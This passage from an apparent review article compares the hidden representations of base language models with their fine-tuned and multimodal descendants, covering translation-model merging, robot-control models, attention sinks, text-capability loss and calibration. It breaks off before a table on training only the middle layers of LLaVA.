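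*S*(*u* → *v*) = |average over inputs of ∇*L* · (*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*′))|

where *L* measures how far the correct answer outscores the best wrong one. The difference *a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*′) is the change in *v*'s input activations when the corrupted input is used at *u*, and ∇*L* is the sensitivity of *L* to those activations. The researchers kept the 400 edges with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

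Importance was concentrated in a few layers. The distributions scored between 0.40 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 (one layer has all the importance) to 1 (every layer is equally important). Attention patterns changed more evenly across layers, and the layers where they changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak but give no correlation coefficient, and their layer-by-layer plots compare importance with attention changes rather than with CKA.

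How much a layer changes during fine-tuning can differ from how much it contributes to the task. If the base model can already do part of the task, training may barely change the layers responsible. A late layer's hidden states can also change a great deal because of changes in earlier layers.

The importance scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by replacing the signals on the top 400 edges with those from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent when they did the same to 400 random edges. The method therefore finds edges that matter more than average, but the large drop for random edges suggests that many others matter too.

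A separate experiment tested why fine-tuning on one task damages performance on another. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B scored 99 per cent lower on a translation dataset after training on film reviews from SST-2. The damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared a larger number of important edges, so the researchers froze the components that both tasks relied on and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations they tested, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2.05 and 84.34 per cent.

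This supports the idea that changes to shared components cause some of the damage. However, the paper reports no control that froze the same number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any part of a model limits how far training can move it, which may be enough to reduce forgetting. The results also cover only the second task, so they don't show how well the partly frozen models learned the first. The researchers also didn't freeze the layers that changed most, which would test more directly whether those changes are necessary.

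### Siblings trained to translate

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Four translate from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, and the other four translate in the opposite direction. They trained each copy on 4.95 million to 10.1 million sentence pairs, with all weights free to change.

Even after this much training, the early layers stayed close to the base, with an average CKA of at least 0.985 over layers 0 to 11. The average over layers 12 to 27 was between 0.92 and 0.96. The results for the final layer depended on which tokens the researchers measured. They averaged hidden states separately over the source sentence and over its translation, which gave the following CKA values at layer 36:

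| Direction | Source: with base | Source: with siblings | Target: with base | Target: with siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| English to Bengali | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| English to Tamil | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| English to Telugu | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Hindi to English | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Bengali to English | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
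| Tamil to English | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Telugu to English | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

In the source columns, the four models that translate from English are far more similar to one another on English text than to the base model. If their similarity came only from what they kept from the base model, they should be about as close to it as to each other. Training on similar tasks apparently changed all four in similar ways.

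On the target side, the same models diverge sharply. The drop occurs almost entirely in the last step, after layer 35, where CKA between siblings was still between 0.69 and 0.89. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers recorded the hidden states. In Hugging Face software, the last recorded state comes after a final normalisation step, which can reduce the influence of a few very large dimensions that dominate CKA in earlier layers.

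The paper's notation suggests that each sibling model may have processed text in its own target language. If so, the low target scores between siblings partly reflect the difference between, say, Hindi and Tamil text. That would also explain why the pattern reverses for translation into English, where the source texts differ and the target text is the same. The comparison with the base avoids this problem because both models process the same text, and its scores also fall sharply for translation out of English. The small-sample bias of ordinary linear CKA, which the study used, can't explain scores this low.

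The paper's averages for layers 28 to 36 are harder to interpret. For English source text, the reported average CKA between siblings is 0.83, yet each of the last three layers is above 0.95. Layers 28 to 33 would have to average about 0.76, after an average of 0.97 in the middle layers. The values for individual layers and the averages may come from different calculations.

### What the differences mean for merging

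Gain and colleagues wanted to know whether several translation models could be merged into one without further training. The simplest method adds each model's weight changes to the base:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the base's weights, θᵢ is the weights of the *i*-th derived model and αᵢ sets its strength. The researchers tested this and three methods that discard some of each model's changes before combining the rest. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column comes from a further test with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian.

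| Model | Indian languages to English | English to Indian languages | English to the other four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.8 | 2.3 | 19.4 |
| Separate model for each language | 32.6 | 18.2 | 24.8 |
| Best merged model | 22.1 | 3.6 | 20.9 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 | 24.8 |

Merging worked much better when the models shared a target language. When they didn't, the merged model lost most of what the separate models had learned. Merging also did less damage with the four languages that the base model already translated fairly well.

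To explain the failures, the researchers compared the separate models' neuron use and hidden-state directions. In the middle and upper layers, the models activated the same feed-forward neurons at nearly the same rates, with cosines typically above 0.98. But the principal angles between their leading directions grew substantially in the upper layers on target text. The researchers plot the median angle for each layer but give no numerical values or chance level, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

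Merging models by adding their weight changes requires coordinate alignment, meaning that the same directions serve the same purpose in each model. Large principal angles suggest that the models' leading directions differ. The low CKA scores rule out a pure rotation as the cause, so rotating one model to match another before merging probably wouldn't be enough.

The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the last layers of the best merged model with those of the separate model for each target language. Replacing the final layer raised average BLEU from 3.6 to 4.2. Replacing the last five raised it to 7.2, whereas replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 4.2. Late layers clearly contribute to the problem, but even with the last five replaced, the score was far below the separate models' 18.2. Much of the damage must lie outside the final layer, because restoring that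 layer alone helped very little even though it had the lowest similarity.

### Robot-control models on one backbone

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT both have a Llama-2-7B backbone. OpenVLA expresses each movement as a series of tokens, each with 256 possible values, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares them on the same images from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks.

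The similarity was above 0.999 from layer 1 to layer 15, then fell from 0.997 to 0.980 between layers 16 and 28. At the last layer, it was between 0.917 and 0.938, depending on the suite. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changes the final third of the backbone and leaves the rest intact. Among four OpenVLA-OFT siblings, each fine-tuned on a different suite, similarity was 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16 and 0.973 to 0.992 at the last layer.

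The sibling comparison used only 30 images. Its scores are cosines between mean activations, so they avoid the small-sample floor that would be a serious problem for ordinary CKA. But averaging over the images leaves a single vector per model at each layer, which contains no information about how the model distinguishes one image from another. That vector also includes any offset common to all inputs, which inflates the cosine. Two models could therefore score 0.999 and still arrange the images differently in activation space.

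Judging a score of 0.973 requires knowing how much a single model's average varies between sets of images. The results are stronger evidence that differences grow with depth than that the early layers are unchanged.

Grant and colleagues also conclude that the switch to continuous outputs affects late layers more than the choice of task suite does. That is plausible, but OpenVLA-OFT also differs from OpenVLA in predicting eight steps of movement at once and letting tokens attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The siblings share all these features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the output format.

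To link the late changes to behaviour, the researchers recorded hidden states while a robot performed one task and inserted them while it attempted another. OpenVLA-OFT's movements followed the recorded task in 77.9 per cent of cases, or 96.4 per cent when near-ties were excluded. They argue that the layers that change most hold these movement programs. However, a late hidden state contains the results of all earlier layers, so replacing it can redirect the robot whichever layer computed the movement.

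### Drift in image and text tokens

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured image and text tokens separately in OpenVLA and π0.5, another robot-control model. They compared the original vision-language model, the model after general robot training, and the model after fine-tuning on LIBERO. For each pair, they computed linear CKA between matching layers and averaged it over layers, so the results show how much each kind of token changed but not in which layers.

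Robot training changed the text representations most in π0.5. In OpenVLA, it largely preserved them and mainly changed the image representations and the averages over text and image tokens. The models differed in this way even though neither gained a new kind of input.

The same study blocked attention from the action tokens to either the text or the images to test what the models needed to produce actions. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks, and the range over the other three suites.

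| Model | Suites | No blocking | Text blocked | Images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 93.5 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Other three | 96.0–99.5 | 96.5–99.0 | 0.0–4.0 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenVLA | Other three | 74.0–75.5 | 0.0 | 16.0–44.0 |

On three of the four suites, π0.5 could generate actions without access to the text tokens, which had changed most, whereas OpenVLA failed completely without access to its text tokens, which had changed little. This is further evidence that change is a poor guide to importance, but blocking access to a token doesn't necessarily remove the token's original information. In OpenVLA, the text comes after the images, so text tokens can also carry visual information. In π0.5, the image tokens can incorporate information from the instruction before the model starts to generate actions. When Shi and colleagues prevented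 this, success on LIBERO-10 fell to zero.

### Task, tokens and size of the update

Across the studies, late hidden states usually differ most from the base model's, but the size of the difference depends on what the new task requires. Final-layer similarity on target text fell to between 0.15 and 0.29 when Qwen learned to write in languages it had handled poorly, but stayed between 0.69 and 0.82 when it learned to translate into English, which it could already write well. Averaging CKA over the whole sequence would have hidden the difference between source and target text.

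Li and colleagues found that attention patterns changed much more in Llama-3.2-1B than in Llama-2-7B. They interpret this as a sign that larger models need less adjustment, but the two models also differed in architecture, batch size and number of passes through the data, so model size may not explain the difference.

Restricting the form of the update doesn't necessarily keep siblings compatible. Gain and colleagues also trained LoRA versions of their models that translate from English into the Indian languages, with a rank of 64 or 128. On their own, these did almost as well as the fully fine-tuned models, with an average BLEU score of 18.0 against 18.2. Merged versions scored below 0.1, even worse than the merged full models. The researchers didn't report CKA for the LoRA versions, so it isn't known whether their hidden states diverged more or whether the merging methods suit LoRA badly.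 To separate the effect of the update's size from that of its form, researchers could train the same model on one task twice, once with LoRA and once with all weights free, and measure similarity at regular intervals.

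## Text representations in a language model and its multimodal extension

Training a language model to accept images also changes how it processes plain text. The derived model may gain visual knowledge that it uses for text tasks, and it may lose some of the base model's abilities.

### Three matched pairs on the same sentences

Wu and colleagues used RSA to compare three base models with their multimodal descendants on the sentences from their reading study. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of a sentence's words into one vector. The distance between two sentences was 1 − *r*, where *r* is Pearson's correlation between the entries of their vectors. The 148 sentences gave 10,878 distances per layer in each model. They then computed Spearman's correlation between the distances in the base model and those in its descendant, and reported the median over layers.

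| Models compared | Backbone training | RSA | Attention divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | all weights | 0.897 | 0.0189 |
| DeepSeek-LLM and DeepSeek-VL | all weights | 0.810 | 0.0197 |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | LoRA | 0.952 | 0.0064 |
| Qwen2 and Mistral | unrelated | 0.574 | not reported |

All three derived models are much closer to their bases than Qwen2 is to Mistral, but none is identical to its base. Comparing a checkpoint with itself gave exactly 1, so the scores below 1 aren't due to computational error. DeepSeek-VL's score falls 0.190 short of 1, which is almost half the 0.426 shortfall between the unrelated models, Qwen2 and Mistral. Qwen2-VL's shortfall is about a quarter of that figure, and Idefics2's is about a tenth. These fractions are rough because they rely on a single unrelated pair, which doesn't include DeepSeek.

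A drop at the final layer, like the one Gain and colleagues found in their translation models, would also barely change a median over 28 layers.

The last column compares attention. For each word, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that word and the earlier ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two such distributions, *P* and *Q*, lie from their average *M*:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

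where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. JSD is 0 for identical distributions and has a maximum of about 0.69 with natural logarithms. For comparison, Wu and colleagues give a range of 0.0001 to 0.0113 per layer for the effect of instruction tuning in other models on the same sentences. The divergences for Qwen2 and DeepSeek are above that range, and the one for Idefics2 is within it.

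Before computing these values, the researchers removed the weight on the first word of each sentence. Many attention heads put most of their weight on an early token regardless of its content, a pattern known as an attention sink, and this can hide differences in the weights on the other words. In DeepSeek, however, average attention to the first word fell from 0.791 in the language model to 0.146 in the multimodal one, so the reported divergence leaves out the largest known change in the model's attention.

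### Why three pairs can't isolate the training method

Idefics2 is the only one of the three models trained with LoRA, and it stayed closest to its base. Wu and colleagues suggest that LoRA preserves text representations better than training every weight. That is plausible, but Idefics2 also differs from the other two in its base model, developer, training data, vision encoder and connector. Any of these differences could have kept its text representations stable, and one LoRA model isn't enough to identify the cause.

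Results also varied widely between the other two models, even though training updated all the weights in both. DeepSeek-VL diverged more from its base than Qwen2-VL did, despite using fewer additional tokens, so the amount of training data alone doesn't explain the ordering.

Training one base model on the same data with and without LoRA would test LoRA's effect. Replacing the image data with an equal amount of text in a third run would measure the effect of images.

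### Similar embeddings, different text scores

Yang and colleagues compared the embeddings of LLaDA with those of five multimodal models derived from it. LLaDA-V, LaViDa and LLaDA-o use a connector to map image features into the language model's input. Lumina-DiMOO and Gestalt instead turn each image into discrete tokens, which they add to the vocabulary.

| Model | Image input | Mean vector length | Mean distance from LLaDA | Cosine | CKA |
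|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | none | 7.82 | – | – | – |
| LLaDA-V | connector | 7.82 | 0.043 | 0.99998 | 0.99997 |
| LaViDa | connector | 7.83 | 0.160 | 0.99976 | 0.99964 |
| LLaDA-o | connector | 8.02 | 1.520 | 0.98136 | 0.97424 |
| Gestalt | discrete tokens | 5.29 | 2.590 | 0.99677 | 0.99494 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | discrete tokens | 0.85 | 7.426 | 0.58795 | 0.43894 |

Gestalt has moved further from LLaDA than LLaDA-o has, but its cosine and CKA are higher. Its vectors have shrunk by about a third but kept nearly the same directions. Shrinking every vector by the same factor, with no other change, would give a mean distance of 7.82 − 5.29 = 2.53, close to the reported 2.59, and a cosine and CKA of exactly 1. Lumina-DiMOO's vectors have also become much shorter, but their directions and arrangement have changed too.

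Yang and colleagues take Gestalt's high similarity scores as a sign that it preserved LLaDA's language structure. They also tested several of the models on text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gestalt scored 49.50 per cent. LLaDA-o scored 25.25 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options, even though its CKA with LLaDA is 0.974. Lumina-DiMOO scored slightly higher than LLaDA-o, at 29.75 per cent, with a CKA of only 0.439.

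High similarity between embeddings therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on text. But these scores don't measure how much ability each model lost, because the comparison doesn't include a score for LLaDA itself. LLaDA-o's later layers may have changed far more than its embeddings, and some low scores may come from the way the test elicits answers. BAGEL, a multimodal model from outside the LLaDA family, scored only 28.02 per cent on MMLU and close to chance on several other tests.

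### Correlations between neurons, and the right base for LLaVA

A representation can also be compared through the relations between its dimensions, often called neurons, instead of the relations between inputs. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, build a graph for each text and layer. Every neuron is a node, and the link between neurons *i* and *j* has the weight

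*a*ᵢⱼ = Pearson's correlation between the values of *i* and *j* across the tokens of the text

Small probes used these graphs to estimate how accurately GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B would predict the words of new passages, with an *R*² of 0.85 to 0.91. Probes that used the activations reached only 0.39 to 0.43. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1 per cent of links in the graphs, the *R*² was still above 0.6.

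Comparing two unrelated models this way first requires working out which of their neurons correspond, a problem known as graph matching. A derived model starts with the same axes as its base, so each neuron already has a natural counterpart in the other model.

The graph has different invariances from CKA. Rescaling any single neuron doesn't change it, but a rotation can alter it completely. In the stretched copy *S* of the four-point example, the two columns have a correlation of 0. Rotating *S* by 45 degrees changes the correlation to 0.8 in magnitude but preserves the distances between inputs. Like the covariance spectrum, the graph doesn't record which token produced which hidden state, so matching graphs wouldn't prove that two models represent the same words alike.

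LLaVA-1.5 started from Vicuna, as Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, and Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Any measure of similarity between Llama 2 and LLaVA-1.5 therefore reflects two rounds of training, and only the second involved images. Comparing all three models would show how much of the difference came from each round.

### Eye movements and brain activity

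Wu and colleagues used human data as an outside standard, because comparing hidden states doesn't show whether a derived model has become a better or worse model of language. Adults read the 148 sentences in a brain scanner while a camera tracked their eyes, which yielded 51 usable eye-movement recordings and 50 usable brain scans.

Readers often jump back to an earlier word, for example to resolve an ambiguity. The researchers tried to predict how often each person jumped between each of 7,421 pairs of words, mainly from the attention weights that a model gives to the same pairs. As a check, they replaced the attention weights with the two words' hidden-state vectors, *h*₁ and *h*₂, along with their difference and entry-by-entry product. They always fitted the regression on four articles and tested it on the fifth. For the scans, they predicted the brain's response about five seconds after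 each backward jump, when blood flow is near its peak.

The first two columns of numbers below show how much better the multimodal model did than its base when the researchers used hidden states. Eye movement prediction is measured in *R*², and brain prediction in Fisher *z* units, which are almost the same as correlations for small values.

| Pair | Eye movements | Brain activity | Change in brain advantage with visual strength |
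|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | +0.0016 | +0.0011 | +0.0017 |
| DeepSeek | +0.0033 | −0.0011 | +0.0025 |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | +0.0010 | −0.0002 | −0.0006 |

Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL predicted backward eye movements better than their bases did. The gains were tiny but statistically significant, and they also appeared with attention weights and in a smaller Qwen2 pair. Idefics2's estimated gain of +0.0010 was not significant, but its 95 per cent interval (−0.0009 to +0.0029) includes the gains for Qwen2-VL, so the eye-movement results don't show that Idefics2 behaves differently.

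On average over the whole cortex, none of the multimodal models predicted brain activity meaningfully better or worse than its base. The researchers tested whether the differences were smaller than 0.01 and found that they were for all three pairs, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. A multimodal model can therefore have an RSA of only 0.810 with its base and still predict brain activity about as well.

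The last column concerns sentences that evoke something visible. Wu and colleagues gave each sentence a visual strength by averaging people's ratings of how strongly its words relate to vision. For each reader and brain location, they then fitted

*D* = α + β*V* + γ*L* + ε

where *D* is the multimodal model's advantage on a sentence, based on attention weights, *V* is the sentence's visual strength in standard deviations and *L* is its number of word pairs. The slope β was positive for Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL and close to zero for Idefics2. A direct test confirmed that both positive slopes were larger than the one for Idefics2, which is better evidence of a difference than the eye-movement results offer.

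The effect is small. Visual strength explained 2.0 per cent of the variation between sentences for Qwen2-VL and 2.8 per cent for DeepSeek-VL, and the slope for the smaller Qwen2 pair was not significant. On the least visual fifth of sentences, the two larger multimodal models did slightly worse than their bases.

Multimodal training adds captions as well as images, and a language model might show the same improvement if it were trained on the captions without the images. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that these models learned from images what visual words mean.

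### A test of visual structure in text

*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) looked for visual knowledge using a task that is easy from a picture but hard from code. The researchers generated short Python programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums as separate lines, each given by its endpoints. The model has to say how many of each shape the program would draw. Both shapes have four corners, so counting corners doesn't distinguish them. The lines appear in random order, so a model that reads the code must first work out which ones belong together. The researchers could also run the program and show the model the picture.

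They compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral, the multimodal model built on it. Both multimodal models did well when given the picture. Given only the code, they did about as badly as their text-only counterparts, whether or not they received worked examples or could reason before answering. LLaVA's results didn't allow a meaningful comparison, because it got only 6 per cent of the answers right even with the picture.

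A model might represent the shapes correctly and still fail to use them in its answer, so Singh and colleagues also examined the hidden states. They averaged each layer's hidden states over the code and tested them in two ways:

- A linear probe predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums, from zero to eight.
- A contrastive probe learned one linear map for the code's hidden states and another for the picture's vector from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The score was how often the mapped code picked out its own picture from a batch, and the reverse.

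Both probes did better than chance and better than the same probes on a randomly initialised model. Text training alone had therefore produced some structure that corresponds to the pictures. But the multimodal models' scores closely followed those of the text-only models, so visual training had added little or nothing. Results were similar with another image encoder and with ordinary captioned photographs.

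These results count against the idea that training on images generally makes a model's text representations more visual, but they don't show that the representations are unchanged. Each model had its own separately fitted probes, so the two models could encode the same visual information in different directions or at different strengths. Averaging over all the code could also hide details about individual lines.

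Differences between the studies could explain why the result for captions seems to conflict with the gain on visually evocative sentences. Wu and colleagues tested other models, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, and looked at how attention relates pairs of words. A model could link visual words in a more humanlike way without forming anything like an image of the scene. The gain was also small enough that a retrieval test might miss it.

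Training can reduce the failure on code, so it isn't a fixed limit of the architecture. Singh and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL to produce, from the code alone, the hidden states that the original produced when given the picture. The training included no shape counts, yet the copy's accuracy on the text version improved substantially, including on drawings more complex than those it had trained on. Ordinary multimodal training apparently does little to make a model build such representations from text.

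### Abilities lost in multimodal training

If multimodal training adds little visual knowledge to text processing, it may mainly damage it. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) extracted the language backbones from several multimodal models and tested them on text alone. The table gives the difference in points from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two multimodal models and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a text-only model from the same family that was trained further on long documents.

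| Test | What it measures | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying exact instructions | −9.6 | −8.9 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −14.3 | −12.5 | +5.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | −9.8 | −7.1 | −4.0 |
| EQ-Bench | Judging emotions in dialogue | −11.2 | −10.3 | −2.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | −2.1 | +3.0 | not reported |
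| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | −1.2 | +4.5 | not reported |
| MBPP | Short programs | +14.2 | +21.4 | not reported |

Most of the losses are in the first four tests, where a program checks the answer against strict rules or has to extract it from free text. In IFEval, for example, the multimodal backbones used commas when told not to, or wrote too few words. They kept most of their knowledge, and their programming improved. Saying only that a model has or hasn't preserved its text ability would therefore be misleading.

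Choi and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their point of comparison, may not be the checkpoint from which multimodal training started. Some of the differences could come from the conversational training that each model received separately. This may be especially relevant to the programming gains.

The amount of change in a model's weights is also a poor predictor of how much capability it loses. Choi and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scaled so that each weight matrix changed as much as it had in Qwen2.5-VL. Its IFEval score fell by 61.4 points, more than six times the loss in Qwen2.5-VL.

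### The attention-sink explanation

Choi and colleagues attribute these losses to damage to the attention sink. Without a sink, an attention head spreads the weight it would have placed there over other tokens, which may disrupt its tracking of exact wording. They argue this matters more for following precise rules than for recalling facts, which models store largely in their feed-forward layers.

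Multimodal training can weaken the sink because of how attention scores arise. For the token at position *q*, the score of an earlier position *p* is

score = (*W*_q *x*_q) · (*W*_k *x*_p) / √*d*_h

where *x*_q and *x*_p are the two positions' inputs to the attention step, *W*_q and *W*_k are trained matrices and *d*_h is the dimension of the head. If training changes *W*_k by a small amount, the score changes in proportion to the length of *x*_p. Sink tokens have a few extremely large entries, so the same weight change can shift their scores more than those of other tokens. Qwen3 rescales the query and key vectors in every head to a standard size, which removes this dependence on length. Qwen2.5 does not.

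The researchers also derived a condition for the sink's survival. Let *a* be the share of attention on the sink in the original model, and let *G* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) be its log-odds. If training changes the gap between the sink's score and any other score by at most *B*, the new share *a*′ satisfies

1 − *a*′ ≤ σ(*B* − *G*)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a share. For Qwen3-VL, the median *G* is 2.36 and the median *B* is 2.06. A head with those values would keep at least 57 per cent of its attention on the sink. For Qwen2.5-VL the medians are 1.18 and 5.01, and the guaranteed share drops to about 2 per cent. The measured attention to the first token agrees with this contrast, averaging 0.70 in Qwen3-VL's late layers and 0.03 in Qwen2.5-VL's.

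The median of *G* over the late layers, which the researchers call Sink Strength, depends only on the language model. Across six multimodal models, its rank correlation with the change in IFEval score was 0.97, so models with a stronger original sink tended to lose less. The correlation was 0.88 in a larger set of 17 models, but 13 of these have a Qwen reference and several share the same one, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Ovis2-8B and Qwen2.5-VL have the same Sink Strength, but Ovis2-8B lost 17.9 points on IFEval and Qwen2.5-VL lost 9.6.

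Choi and colleagues tested the role of images more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on image–text instructions and, in a separate run, on text-only instructions, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps.

| Training steps | Sink Strength, images and text | IFEval, images and text | Sink Strength, text only | IFEval, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 59.9 | 0.41 | 59.9 |
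| 1,000 | 0.54 | 36.8 | 0.65 | 53.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 39.7 | 0.58 | 54.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 43.6 | 0.58 | 55.8 |

Training with images lowered the IFEval score far more than text-only training did, and only the run with images ended with a weaker sink. The text-only run shows that further training doesn't inevitably cause this loss. But the two runs also used different instructions and answers, so the style of the training text could account for part of the gap.

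The timing counts against the sink as the main cause. In the run with images, the IFEval score fell 23 points in the first 1,000 steps, while Sink Strength rose. The score then recovered slightly as the sink weakened. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat Sink Strength as a predictor of a run's final performance, not of when the model loses ability. Sink attention also hardly differed between prompts a given model passed and prompts it failed. The sink may be a useful warning sign for a base model, but the evidence that its collapse causes the losses is weak.

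DeepSeek-VL would make a good further test of this explanation. Its attention to the first word fell by more than four-fifths, and its matched pair had the lowest RSA of the three. If the explanation is right, it should also have lost much of its base's ability to follow exact instructions.

### Confidence without images

A derived model can also lose the ability to judge its own answers. Kim and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and its immediate base, Vicuna-1.5-7B, the same text-only questions from MMLU and the school science set ARC. Accuracy was 53.9 per cent for Vicuna and 39.8 per cent for LLaVA.

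They also measured expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The calculation sorts *n* answers into groups *b* by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b/*n*) × |accuracy in *b* − mean confidence in *b*|

The error was 0.20 for Vicuna and 0.42 for LLaVA. If both models are overconfident throughout, Vicuna's average confidence is about 74 per cent and LLaVA's about 82 per cent, so LLaVA is more confident but right less often. The gap shrank with two other measures of confidence but didn't disappear. Kim and colleagues report similar overconfidence in a Qwen-based family.

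LLaVA's accuracy dropped by 14 points, whereas Choi and colleagues found small changes in knowledge in newer models. LLaVA's training was comparatively short, so a short training run does not guarantee that a model keeps its base model's abilities.

LLaVA's weights may still hold the relevant knowledge despite the lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues froze LLaVA and trained a small module that turns the text of a question into vectors that take the place of the missing image. With this module, accuracy on the same kinds of questions rose to 62.2 per cent, above Vicuna's, and calibration error fell to 0.04.

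They interpret the vectors as an imagined image that restores the model's training conditions. However, the module was trained on 2,000 questions of the same kinds as the test questions, so it may only have learned how to prompt LLaVA for these tests. Generated pictures, which contain real visual input, raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Training the same module on Vicuna would show how much of the improvement is related to images.

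## Images and text inside the shared backbone

A vision-language model could keep images and text in separate regions of its hidden-state space, or it could represent a photograph of a dog much as it represents a sentence about one. If the two representations are similar, later training may have mapped images to representations the base model had already learned from text, or it may have created new shared representations for both.

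Palacios and colleagues asked seven models each question twice, once with an image and once with a caption in its place, and recorded the final token's hidden state each time. For six of the models, they compared checkpoints from before and after visual instruction tuning.

### Agreement at the final token

Their main measure was information imbalance, where values near 0 mean close agreement. Unlike ordinary CKA, it isn't inflated when hidden states have many dimensions.

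After tuning, the states for image and caption prompts were most similar in the middle of the network or somewhat before it. The last two columns of the table come from other experiments on the same models.

| Model | Layers | Image and caption states agree most | States group best by image class | Skipping image tokens does most damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 6–13 | 12 | around 8 |
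| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 36 | 16–22 | 20 | around 16 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 8–13 | 16 | around 12 |

In the grouping experiment, the researchers showed each model pictures from ten classes and asked it to pick the class from a lettered list, with the letters reassigned for each picture. At the best layer, up to 90 per cent of an input's 30 nearest neighbours showed the same class as the input. In later layers this share fell below 40 per cent, as the states grouped by answer letter instead. Images and captions therefore agree most in or near the layers whose states best reflect what a picture shows.

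Tuning reduced the imbalance by at least 85 per cent in layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B and in layers 9 to 25 of OneVision-4B. Both prompts contain the same question, which could make their final states alike whatever the image shows, but this was also true before tuning, so it can't explain the improvement by itself. It is harder to rule out that the final states match simply because the answers do, since tuning teaches the model to answer questions about images.

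Caption states also predicted the neighbours of image states better than image states predicted those of caption states, most clearly in layers 17 to 27 of OneVision-4B. Palacios and colleagues interpret this as a lasting advantage for text, which the backbone learned first. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the advantage probably comes from how the model processes the two inputs rather than from captions containing more information. CKA and neighbourhood overlap followed a similar trend across layers, but the researchers present them only as plots.

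Tuning could have changed the caption states as well as the image states, so these results don't establish that images moved towards the base's text representations. Comparing the tuned model's image states with the base's caption states would test that. LLaVA's backbone was still unmodified Vicuna before tuning, but OneVision's developers had already trained all its weights on 85 million image–text pairs, so its "before" checkpoint may have included multimodal changes.

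### Skipping layers for image tokens

A similarity score can't show whether a model needs the layers in which images and captions agree. Palacios and colleagues therefore disabled image processing in chosen layers, in two ways:

- Attention knockout stops text tokens from attending to image tokens in those layers, while image tokens can still attend to one another.
- Layer skipping does the same and also copies the image tokens' states from the start of the range to its end, so that the layers do no work on them.

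The researchers averaged performance over six benchmarks, scaled so that 1 is the unmodified model and 0 is the model with the image removed from every layer. Skipping the first six layers left performance above 0.9 in all the models. Performance fell to the level of guessing only when the skipped range covered about half the network. When the researchers skipped five layers at a time, performance dropped most at the depths shown in the table, and skipping at the very beginning or end had no effect.

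On text-only tasks, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers brought performance close to chance. Early layers combine pieces of words into words and phrases, and image tokens don't need that step.

The two interventions showed that, between layers 6 and 12, OneVision-4B needed to process the image tokens but did not need attention from text to image. The model apparently processes the image separately in these layers before the text tokens attend to it. In LLaVA, both kinds of processing happen in the same layers.

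After a skip, a layer receives image states in the form they had several layers earlier, so some of the damage may come from that mismatch rather than from the missing computation. The result for the first six layers is easier to interpret, because a mismatch could only have lowered the score.

### Training only the middle layers

Palacios and colleagues then repeated the instruction tuning of LLaVA-7B twice, once updating only layers 6 to 16 of the backbone and once updating only the remaining layers. They did the same for OneVision-4B with layers 8 to 25. They trained the connector in every run. The table gives each result as a percentage of the score after full fine-tuning.

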